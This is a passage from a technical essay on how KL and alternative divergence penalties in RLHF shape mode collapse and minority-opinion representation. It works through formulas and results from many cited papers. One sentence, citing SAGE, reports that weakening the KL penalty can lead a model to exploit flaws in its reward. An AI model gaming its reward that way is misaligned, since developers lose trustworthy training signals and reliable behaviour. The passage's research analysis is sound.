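| 1 | 65% | 27% | 8% | Nash product |
| 10 | 37% | 34% | 30% | Close to max-min |

A developer who chooses β = 0.1 is in effect choosing something close to the utilitarian sum. Most developers choose β for other reasons, such as keeping training stable. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) trains image models with β = 0.01 for generation and 0.02 for editing, partly because editing is more prone to collapse.

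### Why a larger β brings back the reference model's habits

Raising β to 1 would seem to be the obvious remedy. The trouble is that the penalty does two things at once:

−KL(π || reference) = entropy of π + average of ln reference(y) over π's answers

The entropy term rewards variety. The other term, the negative cross-entropy, rewards answers the reference policy already gives often. Because β multiplies both terms, raising β to get more variety also gives more weight to the reference policy's preferences.

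Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, but the reference policy gives it only 20% of the time. At β = 0.1 the trained model gives the first answer 94% of the time, and at β = 1 only 27%. A β of about 0.23 gives roughly 60%. But if 80% of people preferred the first answer, a model trained with the same β would give it 99% of the time, so no single β matches people's preferences on every question.

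An uneven reference policy weights people unequally. The trained model still maximizes isoelastic welfare with an inequality aversion of β, but each supporter of answer y counts reference(y)^β times. In this example, a supporter of the second answer counts 1.15 times as much as a supporter of the first at β = 0.1, and four times as much at β = 1. Raising β therefore increases the inequality aversion but also makes people's weights more unequal.

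Real reference policies can be very uneven. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts and found that the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause the imbalance. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a longer response is usually far less likely than a shorter one, whatever opinion it expresses.

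This also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes mode collapse or prevents it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, blame collapse on penalties that are too strong. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference policy can give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct but guarantees little, because a probability above zero can still be as small as one in a billion. The penalty does reduce collapse compared with no penalty, but a typical β is too small to keep the model proportional, and a strong penalty produces narrow output if the reference policy is narrow.

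### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues asked what penalty would make the trained policy match the reward model's preferences exactly, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). They wrote the penalty as an unknown function R(π(y)) added to the reward. At the best policy, r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) R′(π(y)) must be the same for every answer. Since r(y) should equal ln π(y) plus a constant, this becomes a differential equation, whose solution is

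R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants don't affect which policy is best. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so the answer is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference policy. They call this preference matching.

The plain version of preference matching failed on real text. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's words are on average, and a high value usually indicates unnatural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, perplexity was about 7 after standard RLHF but 2,344 after preference matching. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so nearly all possible sequences are meaningless. An entropy bonus encourages the model to spread its probability over these sequences, which the reward model was not trained to score.

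Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy bonus only for responses that are likely enough under the reference policy, and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest. To measure success, they took two responses to each prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the trained model's relative preference and the reward model's. The average fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

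These gains are less impressive than they look. In the Llama comparison, β was 1, and standard RLHF had barely moved the model from its reference policy. At β = 0.1, the improvement was only from 1.53 to 1.33. The version that reached 1.57 matched the reward model better than the standard model did, but it had higher perplexity (5.64 against 4.82), wrote responses more than twice as long, and was less varied as measured by entropy (0.79 against 1.05). Even a perfect match would still reproduce the reward model's compromise between groups.

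### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep both parts of the KL penalty but weight them separately. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

average reward + γ × entropy of π + β × average of ln reference(y)

The best policy is proportional to reference(y)^(β/γ) × share(y)^(1/γ), where γ is the paper's α. Setting γ = β gives standard RLHF, while γ = 1 and β = 0 gives preference matching.

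In welfare terms, γ now sets the aversion to inequality, and β alone determines how much the reference policy skews people's votes. For the population that prefers the first answer 60/40 and the reference policy that gives it 20% of the time, the model gives that answer 57% of the time with γ = 1 and β = 0.1, compared with 27% under standard RLHF at β = 1.

Soft Preference Learning resembles raising the temperature, which flattens a model's distribution when it generates text. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately, so small chances of a nonsensical token add up over a long response. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole responses, with γ/β as the temperature, without changing their order from most to least likely.

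Slocum and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B models, using the DPO form of the objective with β = 0.1:

- For chat, they generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature in all nine combinations, and did better than every sampling method they tried in six.
- For mathematics, they let the models attempt each problem up to 128 times. On the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. It needed only 84 attempts to match what standard DPO achieved in 128.
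- On multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the models' confidence matched their accuracy better, and they were about as accurate as before.

Quality fell as γ rose. Standard DPO was best on the easy and medium mathematics problems, and more varied models were less likely to be right on their first attempt. In chat, the best results came from settings between standard training and γ = 1, which would make the model proportional. Unlike raising the ordinary temperature, the method never produced mostly nonsense, even when γ was eleven times β. But a developer who wants a fully proportional model will probably lose some quality.

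### Collapse as the correct solution

The formula for π* implies that better training can't cure this kind of collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, make this argument by comparing any two answers:

ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[reference(y₁)/reference(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

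If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, a small β turns a small difference in reward into a huge difference in probability. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common choice, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. More computing power or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to this ratio.

If two answers have the same reward, the trained model keeps the reference policy's ratio between them, whatever β is. For example, if the reference policy gives one of two equally good answers 15 times as often as the other, the trained model can be expected to split between them at about 94% to 6%. Lowering β removes bad answers but doesn't change the split between the two good ones.

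Their remedy is to change the rewards. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, works as follows:

1. Set a threshold reward above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the reference policy gives most often. Call it z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β[ln reference(z) − ln reference(y)].

Substituting the new rewards into the formula for π* cancels reference(y), so every good answer gets the same probability. In the example, where β = 0.1 and both answers start with a reward of 1, the rarer answer's reward rises to 1.27 and the split becomes 50/50.

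GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the standard runs ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and still got the format right. In a test on creative chat prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of response rose from 3.96 with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, to 4.14 with MARA and the usual reverse KL penalty. But the score for diversity of meaning fell slightly, from 0.193 to 0.186.

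MARA is designed for tasks with several good solutions, and it doesn't make an answer's probability proportional to its support. If all three answers to the poll on AI cleared the threshold, each would get a third of the probability, as under the max-min rule. If the threshold excluded "too slow", that answer would get almost no probability. A minority's size therefore has no effect on its share once its answer clears the threshold. In free text, each wording that clears the threshold gets equal probability, so an opinion that people can phrase in more ways gets a larger total share.

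### Competing explanations

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing average reward causes mode collapse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already described collapse as a flaw in that objective, but Sinha and colleagues add an account of how it happens during training. The training signal for each answer is its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

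Suppose a model gives two good answers 40% and 20% of the time, each with a reward of 1, and a bad answer with a reward of 0 the other 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.4. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage. This is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the more common good answer and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the other, so the gap between them widens even though they are equally good.

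With exact updates, a KL penalty would do more than soften this process, which is all Sinha and colleagues say it does. The penalty adds β × ln[reference(y)/π(y)] to each answer's reward, and this bonus grows as the answer becomes rarer, so training could settle only at π*. In practice, β may be so small that the correction comes too late. Training also relies on samples, and an answer that no longer appears in them can't receive the bonus.

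Dymetman's explanation is that real models may be unable to represent π*. When several answers are equally correct, the ideal policy is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed. A model that can't represent this policy can often still learn to repeat a few correct answers, and a small β favours this because it makes correctness matter more than variety.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The total variation distance from the ideal policy eventually reached about 0.67, although the same model could represent a policy with a distance of only 0.37. That policy must be correct at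 least 63% of the time, but the trained one was correct almost always, so some of the variety was lost in exchange for accuracy.

The three explanations make different predictions about answers with equal rewards:

| Source of collapse | What happens to equally good answers | Effect of a smaller β |
|---|---|---|
| The correct optimum (GX-Chen and colleagues) | They keep the reference policy's ratio | None on the ratio |
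| Training on average reward (Sinha and colleagues) | Whichever is ahead takes over | Less to stop it |
| A limited model (Dymetman) | The model drops those it can't combine | Fewer survive |

Collapse in experiments goes further than the correct optimum predicts, so the optimum can't be the only cause. In the test with 1 and 2, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, but some apparently settled on 2. At the optimum, 1 would have stayed more likely than 2 in every run.

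Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to move across a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both early in training. An entropy bonus that favoured all successful paths equally would lead to a split of 35 to 7, or 83% to 17%, but standard training ended with nearly 100% at the first end point.

Dymetman's example supports two of the explanations. The last token depends only on the middle one, so a model that is never wrong can pair each middle token with only one first token. Such a model can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. This limit explains the loss of the other six, but not why training then dropped 111 and 222. A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 is just as correct as one that always produces 000, and it can be closer to the reference policy, so the objective ranks it higher.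 The training process must therefore have caused the loss of 111 and 222.

I think the optimum is still the main explanation for contested opinions. More people prefer one answer than another, so the rewards differ, and a β of 0.1 is enough to nearly erase a 40% minority even if training works perfectly. The other two explanations matter more for ties, such as several correct proofs or equally popular answers. Because of them, setting β = 1 with an even reference wouldn't guarantee a proportional model.

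Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of its answer in the current batch of samples. This cancels the advantage of common answers, so the model settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Training then follows the gradient of Σ r(y) ln π(y), and maximizing this sum is equivalent to minimizing forward KL from a target proportional to the rewards. If the reward is the share of people who favour an answer, maximizing the sum again maximizes the Nash product.

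On three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, the share of valid answers the model found rose from 16% to 44%, 32% to 90%, and 10% to 61%. However, the method requires a way to tell when two responses give the same answer, and its frequency estimates are noisy when there are many possible answers. Like the Nash product, it also depends on which reward counts as zero, which Bradley-Terry rewards don't determine.

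Other developers have tried weakening or removing the KL penalty to get more variety on tasks with checkable answers. *SAGE* (2026) reports that this can increase the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts, but often makes training unstable, lowers accuracy on the first attempt or leads the model to exploit flaws in the reward. For opinions, the formula for π* suggests that weakening the penalty would reduce variety, since a smaller β means a larger exponent.

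### Does sharpening remove noise?

The best argument for a small β, which Slocum and colleagues raise themselves, is that annotators make mistakes. Raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time in their training dataset of chat comparisons, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If so, raising shares to a high power works like a majority vote, which may be one reason why quality fell at high values of γ. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 37% disagreement rate, but as an example of natural variation in preferences.

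If every comparison were equally contested, a 37% disagreement rate would correspond to a split of roughly 75/25. At β = 0.1, the trained model would favour the majority's answer by about 59,000 to 1. This would be an excellent result if the minority's answers were all mistakes, since a model that reproduced the 75/25 split would be wrong a quarter of the time. But if the minority wanted something else, they would almost never get it.

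But even a fair amount of noise doesn't justify such a small β. Suppose people's real preferences are 70/30 and every annotator mistakenly picks the answer they like less 10% of the time. The observed split is then 66/34, and with an even reference, β = 0.78 would restore it to 70/30. For β = 0.1 to be right, annotators would have to make mistakes about 45% of the time, and two of them would disagree on half of all comparisons rather than 37%.

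The right correction also depends on the question. If everyone agrees and all the disagreement in the labels is error, the best β is as small as training allows. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. To follow them, a developer could use a small γ for factual questions and a γ near 1 for contested ones. Training with a single β for every prompt treats a minority political view the same way as a labeling mistake.

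## Replacing reverse KL with another penalty

With reverse KL at β = 0.1, an answer that 20% of people prefer appears about once in a million replies. Raising β makes the answer more common, but also keeps the model closer to the reference policy. A developer can instead change the penalty so that an answer's share falls more slowly as its reward drops. Forward KL does this, and at the same β the answer appears in about 3.5% of replies. Some other divergences eliminate the answer entirely.

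### How a losing answer's share depends on its reward gap

Most of the candidates are f-divergences, so one calculation covers them. The developer maximizes

average reward − β × Σ reference(y) f(u(y)), with u(y) = policy(y) / reference(y)

The ratio u(y) shows how far training has raised or lowered an answer. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another makes no difference to the total. If f′ is the slope of f, it follows that r(y) − β f′(u(y)) is the same for every answer that keeps some probability. For two answers this means

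f′(u of the winner) − f′(u of the loser) = Δ/β

where Δ is the reward gap.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and people prefer one of them 80/20. The Bradley-Terry gap is then ln 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the right-hand side is 13.9. Write p for the losing answer's share after training, so that the two ratios are 2p and 2(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

| Penalty | Slope f′(u) | Losing answer's share p | Result |
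|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ln u + 1 | p/(1 − p) = exp(−Δ/β) | 0.0001% |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 1/p − 1/(1 − p) = 2Δ/β | 3.5% |
| Jensen-Shannon | ln[2u/(1 + u)] | p/(1 − p) = exp(−Δ/β) × (1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p) | 0.00003% |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | p = ½ − Δ/(8β), or 0 if this is negative | 0 |
| Total variation | −½ below u = 1, ½ above | ½ if Δ is below β, 0 if it is above | 0 |

Under reverse KL, the losing answer's share of replies falls exponentially with the gap. Doubling the gap, to that of a 94/6 split, cuts the share from one in a million to one in a trillion. Under forward KL, the slope −1/u becomes so steep near zero that the share falls only in inverse proportion to the gap. The share is roughly β × reference(y)/Δ, so the same doubling cuts it from 3.5% to 1.8%. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives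 exact formulas for rewards of 0 and 1, which give the same two results once β is divided by the gap.

When u is small, the slope of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to ln(2u), which is logarithmic like reverse KL's. The losing answer's share therefore falls exponentially here too, and ends up at a third of what it is under reverse KL. This may be surprising, because *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) groups Jensen-Shannon with forward KL as "mass-covering".

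Chi-squared (in Pearson's version, with the reference policy in the denominator) and total variation have a finite slope at u = 0, so a large enough gap outweighs the penalty for removing the last of an answer's probability. Under chi-squared, the answer's share falls linearly as the gap grows and reaches zero when the gap is 4β. At β = 0.1 that is a gap of 0.4, so even a 40% minority, whose gap is 0.405, gets no share. Under total variation, the penalty rises by β for each unit of probability moved, however much has already moved, so the policy moves either all of the answer's probability or none of it.

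Wang and colleagues use the same condition to extend DPO to other divergences. Their method, f-DPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO's loss with f′ of the ratio. It requires f′ to be undefined at zero, which admits forward and reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon but excludes chi-squared and total variation. In practice, this technical requirement separates penalties that can only lower an answer's probability from those that can reduce it to zero.

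### Comparing penalties at equal strength

The strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the divergence. When the policy is still close to the reference, f-DPO's Jensen-Shannon penalty is half as strong as forward or reverse KL, and chi-squared is twice as strong as KL. Doubling β to compensate for the weaker Jensen-Shannon penalty raises the losing answer's share to 0.03%, several hundred times its share under reverse KL at β = 0.1. Papers also define the Jensen-Shannon penalty differently. Wang and colleagues use twice the standard Jensen-Shannon divergence, while Li and colleagues use the standard one. With the standard definition, the losing answer would get only about three in ten trillion replies at β = 0.1.

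For a fairer comparison, we can tune β separately for each penalty so that a view with 20% support gets 20% of replies, then compare the shares that views with more or less support receive. The reference policy still gives both answers equally often.

| Penalty | β | Share of a 40% view | Share of a 20% view | Share of a 1% view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| Forward KL | 0.74 | 37% | 20% | 7% |
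| Jensen-Shannon | 1.81 | 39% | 20% | 3% |
| Chi-squared | 0.58 | 41% | 20% | 0 |

Total variation is missing because it can't produce 20% except in a tie, where every split is equally good.

Once tuned, the penalties treat large minorities almost alike and differ mainly on small ones. Forward KL gives the 1% view seven times its share of the population. Chi-squared removes every view with less than about 9% support. Only reverse KL matches all three figures, and no other f-divergence can do so for every split and any number of answers, because proportional output requires the slope to be a logarithm. So the problem is the small β, and a developer who wants a proportional model and has an even reference policy has no reason to give up reverse KL.

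Forward KL has a clear advantage at the small β most developers use. But it also narrows the gaps between minorities of very different sizes. At β = 0.1, a 40% view gets 11% of replies, a 20% view gets 3.5% and a 1% view gets 1.1%. If the 1% view is a mistake or a prank, the developer may not want to preserve its full share while cutting the 20% view's share by four-fifths.

Forward KL also protects the reference policy's opinions, not the public's. Apart from a constant, the penalty term is

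−KL(reference || policy) = Σ reference(y) ln policy(y)

This is the logarithm of a Nash product for an imaginary population whose favourite answers are distributed like the reference policy's output. The developer therefore maximizes average reward plus β times this logarithm. If the reference policy gives the 20% view only 1% of the time, that view gets 0.07% of replies under forward KL at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues also warn that switching to forward KL doesn't guarantee variety.

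### Wasserstein penalties

With a Wasserstein penalty, the cost of a change depends on how far the probability moves.

The best policy is easy to find if we follow each bit of the reference policy's probability separately. Moving a bit from answer y to answer z gains r(z) − r(y) in reward and costs β × distance(y, z). The bit should therefore go wherever reward minus cost is highest, and it should stay where it is unless some answer satisfies

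r(z) − r(y) > β × distance(y, z)

Total variation is the special case in which all different answers are one unit apart. For the 80/20 split at β = 0.1, the losing answer keeps its full 50% if it is more than 13.9 units from the winner and otherwise drops to zero. Multiplying every distance by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so β means little until the developer has fixed the units of distance.

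Near-duplicate responses merge first. If two phrasings of one opinion are 0.01 units apart and β = 0.1, a reward difference of just over 0.001 moves all the probability to the higher-reward phrasing. This does little harm, since the opinion survives. Distant views last longer because only a much larger reward gap can outweigh the penalty for moving probability between them.

As a result, a W1 penalty can remove views in between. The reward model fitted to groups A and B implied a distribution of (0.55, 0.26, 0.19), so "low" has a reward 0.75 above "middle" and 1.06 above "high". Suppose the reference policy is uniform, neighbouring answers are one unit apart and β is 0.6. Moving probability from "middle" to "low" gains 0.75 in reward and adds a penalty of 0.6, so all of the probability on "middle" moves. Moving it from "high" to "low" gains 1.06 but adds a penalty of 1.2, so "high" keeps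 its probability. The trained model outputs "low" two-thirds of the time, "high" one-third of the time and "middle" never, even though "middle" has a higher reward than "high". Squared W2, used as a pooling rule, made "middle" the main answer.

### How the 2026 Wasserstein method measures distance

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) applies a Wasserstein penalty to the choice of each token instead of to whole answers. The distance between two tokens is the straight-line distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the reference model. To save computing time, the method keeps only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treats all other tokens as infinitely far away. It also smooths the distance, which turns the sharp threshold into a steep curve. Each training step took only 2.5% longer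 than with KL.

The paper's example is a model that describes a picture of a cat. Under Jensen-Shannon divergence, a policy that outputs "kitten" instead of "cat" is as far from the reference as one that outputs "table", but under Wasserstein distance it is much closer. A Wasserstein penalty is therefore small when the policy replaces a word with a near-synonym and large when it changes the subject.

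This distance may be the wrong one for opinions. "Too fast" and "too slow" differ by one word, and words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. Reversing an opinion could then incur a smaller penalty than paraphrasing it at length. Na and colleagues also report that the ten most likely next tokens were closer in meaning after training with Wasserstein distance than with reverse KL. They count this as better coherence, but it could also mean less variety. To protect distinct views, a developer would need a distance between whole answers that reflects their positions.

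The formulas above also apply less directly when the penalty is computed token by token. For reverse KL, the penalties on individual tokens add up to the penalty on the whole answer, so the developer can use either. This isn't true in general for the other divergences. For example, an experiment with token-level total variation doesn't test the all-or-nothing rule for whole answers.

### Experiments on human preferences

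The 2023 f-DPO experiments directly measured the trade-off between accuracy and variety, though in models that are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, on a public set of chat comparisons. They measured accuracy as how often the trained model ranked the response people chose above the one they rejected, and variety by entropy and the share of distinct word pairs.

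| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Halfway between the two KLs | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Jensen-Shannon behaved almost exactly like reverse KL, as the slopes suggest it should. The "halfway" penalty is an α-divergence that would leave the losing answer 0.9% of replies in the 80/20 case. Forward KL gave the most variety but was barely more accurate than a coin toss. In an earlier test where GPT-2-large wrote film reviews, forward KL also had the highest entropy and reverse KL the lowest.

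Na and colleagues compared more penalties on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They tuned β separately for each one and had GPT-4 judge the results against those of a model trained with reverse KL. The figures show how often each penalty won:

| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 61% | 62% |
| Chi-squared | 54% | 34% |
| Halfway between the two KLs | 30% | 52% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 20% | 42% |
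| Total variation | 5% | 38% |
| Forward KL | 4% | 56% |

The Wasserstein penalty was the only one to win on both tasks, but its lead on summaries shrank to 53% with the larger Gemma-7B. Each figure comes from five rounds of 50 prompts.

Forward KL's optimum has the same form in both tasks, so it doesn't easily explain the drop from 56% on dialogue to 4% on summaries. Na and colleagues blame unstable training. Their program estimates every penalty from the policy's own samples. For forward KL, this means multiplying by reference(y)/policy(y), which can become very large when the policy gives an answer almost no probability. Wang and colleagues had the same trouble when they added forward KL or Jensen-Shannon to the reward in ordinary RLHF.

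### Experiments on problems with checkable answers

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the samples from the reference policy. Their method, DPH-RL, which they presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, has three steps:

1. Before training, the model attempts every problem eight times.
2. Problems that it nearly always solves go into one set, and the rest into another.
3. Training uses only the reward on the harder problems. On the mastered ones it uses only a divergence penalty, which it calculates from correct solutions that the model wrote before training.

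With forward KL, the last step amounts to practising old solutions so as not to forget them.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, was trained to write database queries and tested on similar problems (Bird), different databases (Spider) and mathematics, which this training did not include. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. For mathematics, the percentage is an average over six tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

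| Training | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the direction of KL made almost no difference. DPH-RL helped on the other tests, where the model trained with reverse KL had forgotten solutions and the DPH-RL models had kept most of them. Keeping them didn't reduce accuracy on Bird, where the first-choice answer was right 60% of the time with forward KL, 63% with Jensen-Shannon and 60% with reverse KL. Li and colleagues also report that reverse KL led to a single style of solution and forward KL to several. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model, on mathematics, both versions of DPH-RL again solved more problems over many attempts than reverse KL (70.4% and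 70.7%, against 68.0%).

Some of the credit belongs to the design of DPH-RL, which never applies the reward and the penalty to the same problem. Mastered problems get only the penalty, so every divergence has the same optimum there, the reference policy. This is probably why Jensen-Shannon did so well here despite its exponential formula. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen-Shannon penalty to all problems, the model solved 76.6% of the Bird problems in 16 attempts, more than before training, but its first-choice accuracy fell to 57%.

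Other work supports the idea that reverse KL lets a model forget. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a mathematics model from its best checkpoint. Increasing β greatly reduced the reverse KL from that checkpoint but reduced the forward KL much less, which means the policy was still dropping solutions the checkpoint gave. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed a decline in test scores, while β = 1 prevented the decline but also stopped the model from improving. Their remedy resembles DPH-RL's, since it adds a correct solution from the checkpoint to every batch of attempts.

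*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* tests how well three sizes of Qwen3 model retain mathematics when they learn it first and general chat second. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 26 with reverse KL and 73 with forward KL, on a scale where 100 means no loss in mathematics and 0 means as much loss as with no penalty. The paper's own method applies forward KL only to the relative frequencies of correct answers, so the policy can abandon wrong answers without being penalized. With this method, the model scored 75 and learned chat slightly better than with forward KL.

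Developers can also use forward KL as the main objective rather than as a penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes a method that samples a group of answers, assigns each a target probability proportional to its reward, and moves the policy towards that target distribution. On hard combinatorial problems, the method reached 43.9% of the best possible quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics. Their method penalizes each token for the divergence that follows it in the answer, because an early word affects everything after it. In one comparison on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reverse KL solved more problems in 16 attempts on five of six tests, including 85% against 76% on a standard set of 500 problems and 32% against 22% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition.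 On the 2025 AIME, forward KL scored higher, 19% against 12%. With a different adjustment to the penalty, reverse KL did better on only four tests and worse on the standard set. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the model's output more random than is useful for mathematics. Unlike DPH-RL, their method applies the penalty to problems the model is still learning to solve, where the reference policy gives many wrong answers.

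Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, doubt that any of these penalties is enough. They prove that under a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy if the reward gap is large enough relative to β. The formulas above show that this also happens under forward KL, but only with a far larger gap. The gap must exceed about 7β under reverse KL, and about 500β under forward KL, to push one of two equally likely answers below 0.1%. In their experiments, GRPO eventually collapsed with either a KL or a Jensen-Shannon penalty.

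The alternative, Mesh Learning, prompts the model to try four strategies for each problem. It penalizes the forward KL from an even split to the strategies' relative growth since the start of training. Qwen3-4B trained with it solved 57% of the 2026 AIME problems, compared with 43% for GRPO with or without a KL penalty and 40% with Jensen-Shannon.

### From diverse solutions to diverse opinions

Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem earn the same reward, so every f-divergence keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as the reference policy, and the choice of penalty shouldn't affect the optimum. The differences in these experiments must come largely from how training works, such as whether lost solutions reappear in the samples. Contested opinions have unequal rewards, so the choice of penalty does change the optimum for them. In the 80/20 case, forward KL leaves the minority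 about 36,000 times as much probability as reverse KL does, a difference the mathematics experiments don't test.

They also set a lower standard for treating an answer as preserved. Counting the problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts shows whether a solution is still available, but not how often it appears. An answer with a 3.5% share has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, so it would usually count as preserved. But a user normally asks once, and people who hold the 20% view would then hear it only 3.5% of the time, less than a fifth as often as their numbers warrant.

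In mathematics, a checker determines which answers to protect, but for opinions the developer would have to list the acceptable views. Forward KL restricted to that list would then preserve the reference policy's balance among those views, even if the public's balance is different. Mesh Learning's target has a similar limitation because it favours equal growth for every strategy, regardless of how many people support each one.

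A loss of variety may also be harder to notice on opinion surveys than on open-ended mathematics, where Huang, Xu and Li saw accuracy drop suddenly once the model had lost too many strategies. They say this needn't happen on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, because the model can keep scoring well with a single strategy. Most opinion surveys also offer only a few options, and they have no correct answers, so there is no drop in accuracy to alert the developer.

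The preference experiments are more relevant here, but they measure variety in wording rather than in opinions. A model can have high entropy while expressing only the majority's opinion in many different ways. The experiments do show that forward KL, with samples from the reference policy, is a practical way to preserve what a model could already say, but this does little for a minority's view if the reference policy rarely expresses it.

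### Axioms that depend on the penalty

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, and changing the penalty can change which axioms a trained policy satisfies. According to a secondhand account, Korkmaz found that social-choice axioms hold for the equilibrium of a preference game with a KL penalty, but not with every convex penalty. Simple examples confirm that some axioms depend on the penalty.

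In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use the preference game behind Nash learning, with a general penalty, to choose among AI systems. If the penalty is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, the game has exactly one equilibrium. They note that a common choice is the sum of squared probabilities, sometimes with an added penalty for expensive systems.

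Independence of clones is the axiom that adding a copy of an answer shouldn't change the total probability of that answer and its copies. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer y to answer z. With a KL penalty, β = 0.2 and a reference policy that gives each answer 50%, the equilibrium policy outputs y 73% of the time and z 27%. If we split z into two identical answers and divide its reference probability equally between them, each copy gets 13.5% and y stays at 73%.

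If the penalty is instead 0.2 times the sum of squared probabilities, the equilibrium is 75% for y and 25% for z. After the split, y falls to 67% and the two copies of z get 17% each, or a third in total. Nobody's opinion has changed, but dividing z's probability into two parts reduces the sum of squares, so the penalty favours answers that have copies. In a language model, different phrasings of one opinion would have this effect. Like KL, the other f-divergences pass the test, because identical answers always end up with the same ratio u.

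Reverse KL is the only member of the family that satisfies a stricter axiom, which requires that, with fixed rewards, the odds between two answers not depend on which other answers are available. Forward KL violates this axiom. In the 80/20 case, it makes the winner 28 times as likely as the loser, but this falls to 21 times if we add a third answer with the same reward as the winner and make the reference policy even over all three.

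Wasserstein penalties can violate an axiom that every f-divergence satisfies. Under this axiom, training shouldn't reduce an answer's probability by a larger proportion than that of an answer with a lower reward. In the example with β = 0.6, "middle" lost all its probability while "high", which has a lower reward, lost none. A developer who wants to keep distant views may accept this, but the people who wanted "middle" could reasonably complain.

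## Protecting the worst-off group

None of the penalties above depends on which group loses when the policy stops giving an answer. They compare the policy with the reference policy, and the reward model has already combined the groups' preferences. A developer who wants to protect a minority directly can keep a separate reward for each group and train the policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. This is the max-min rule.

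### MaxMin-RLHF

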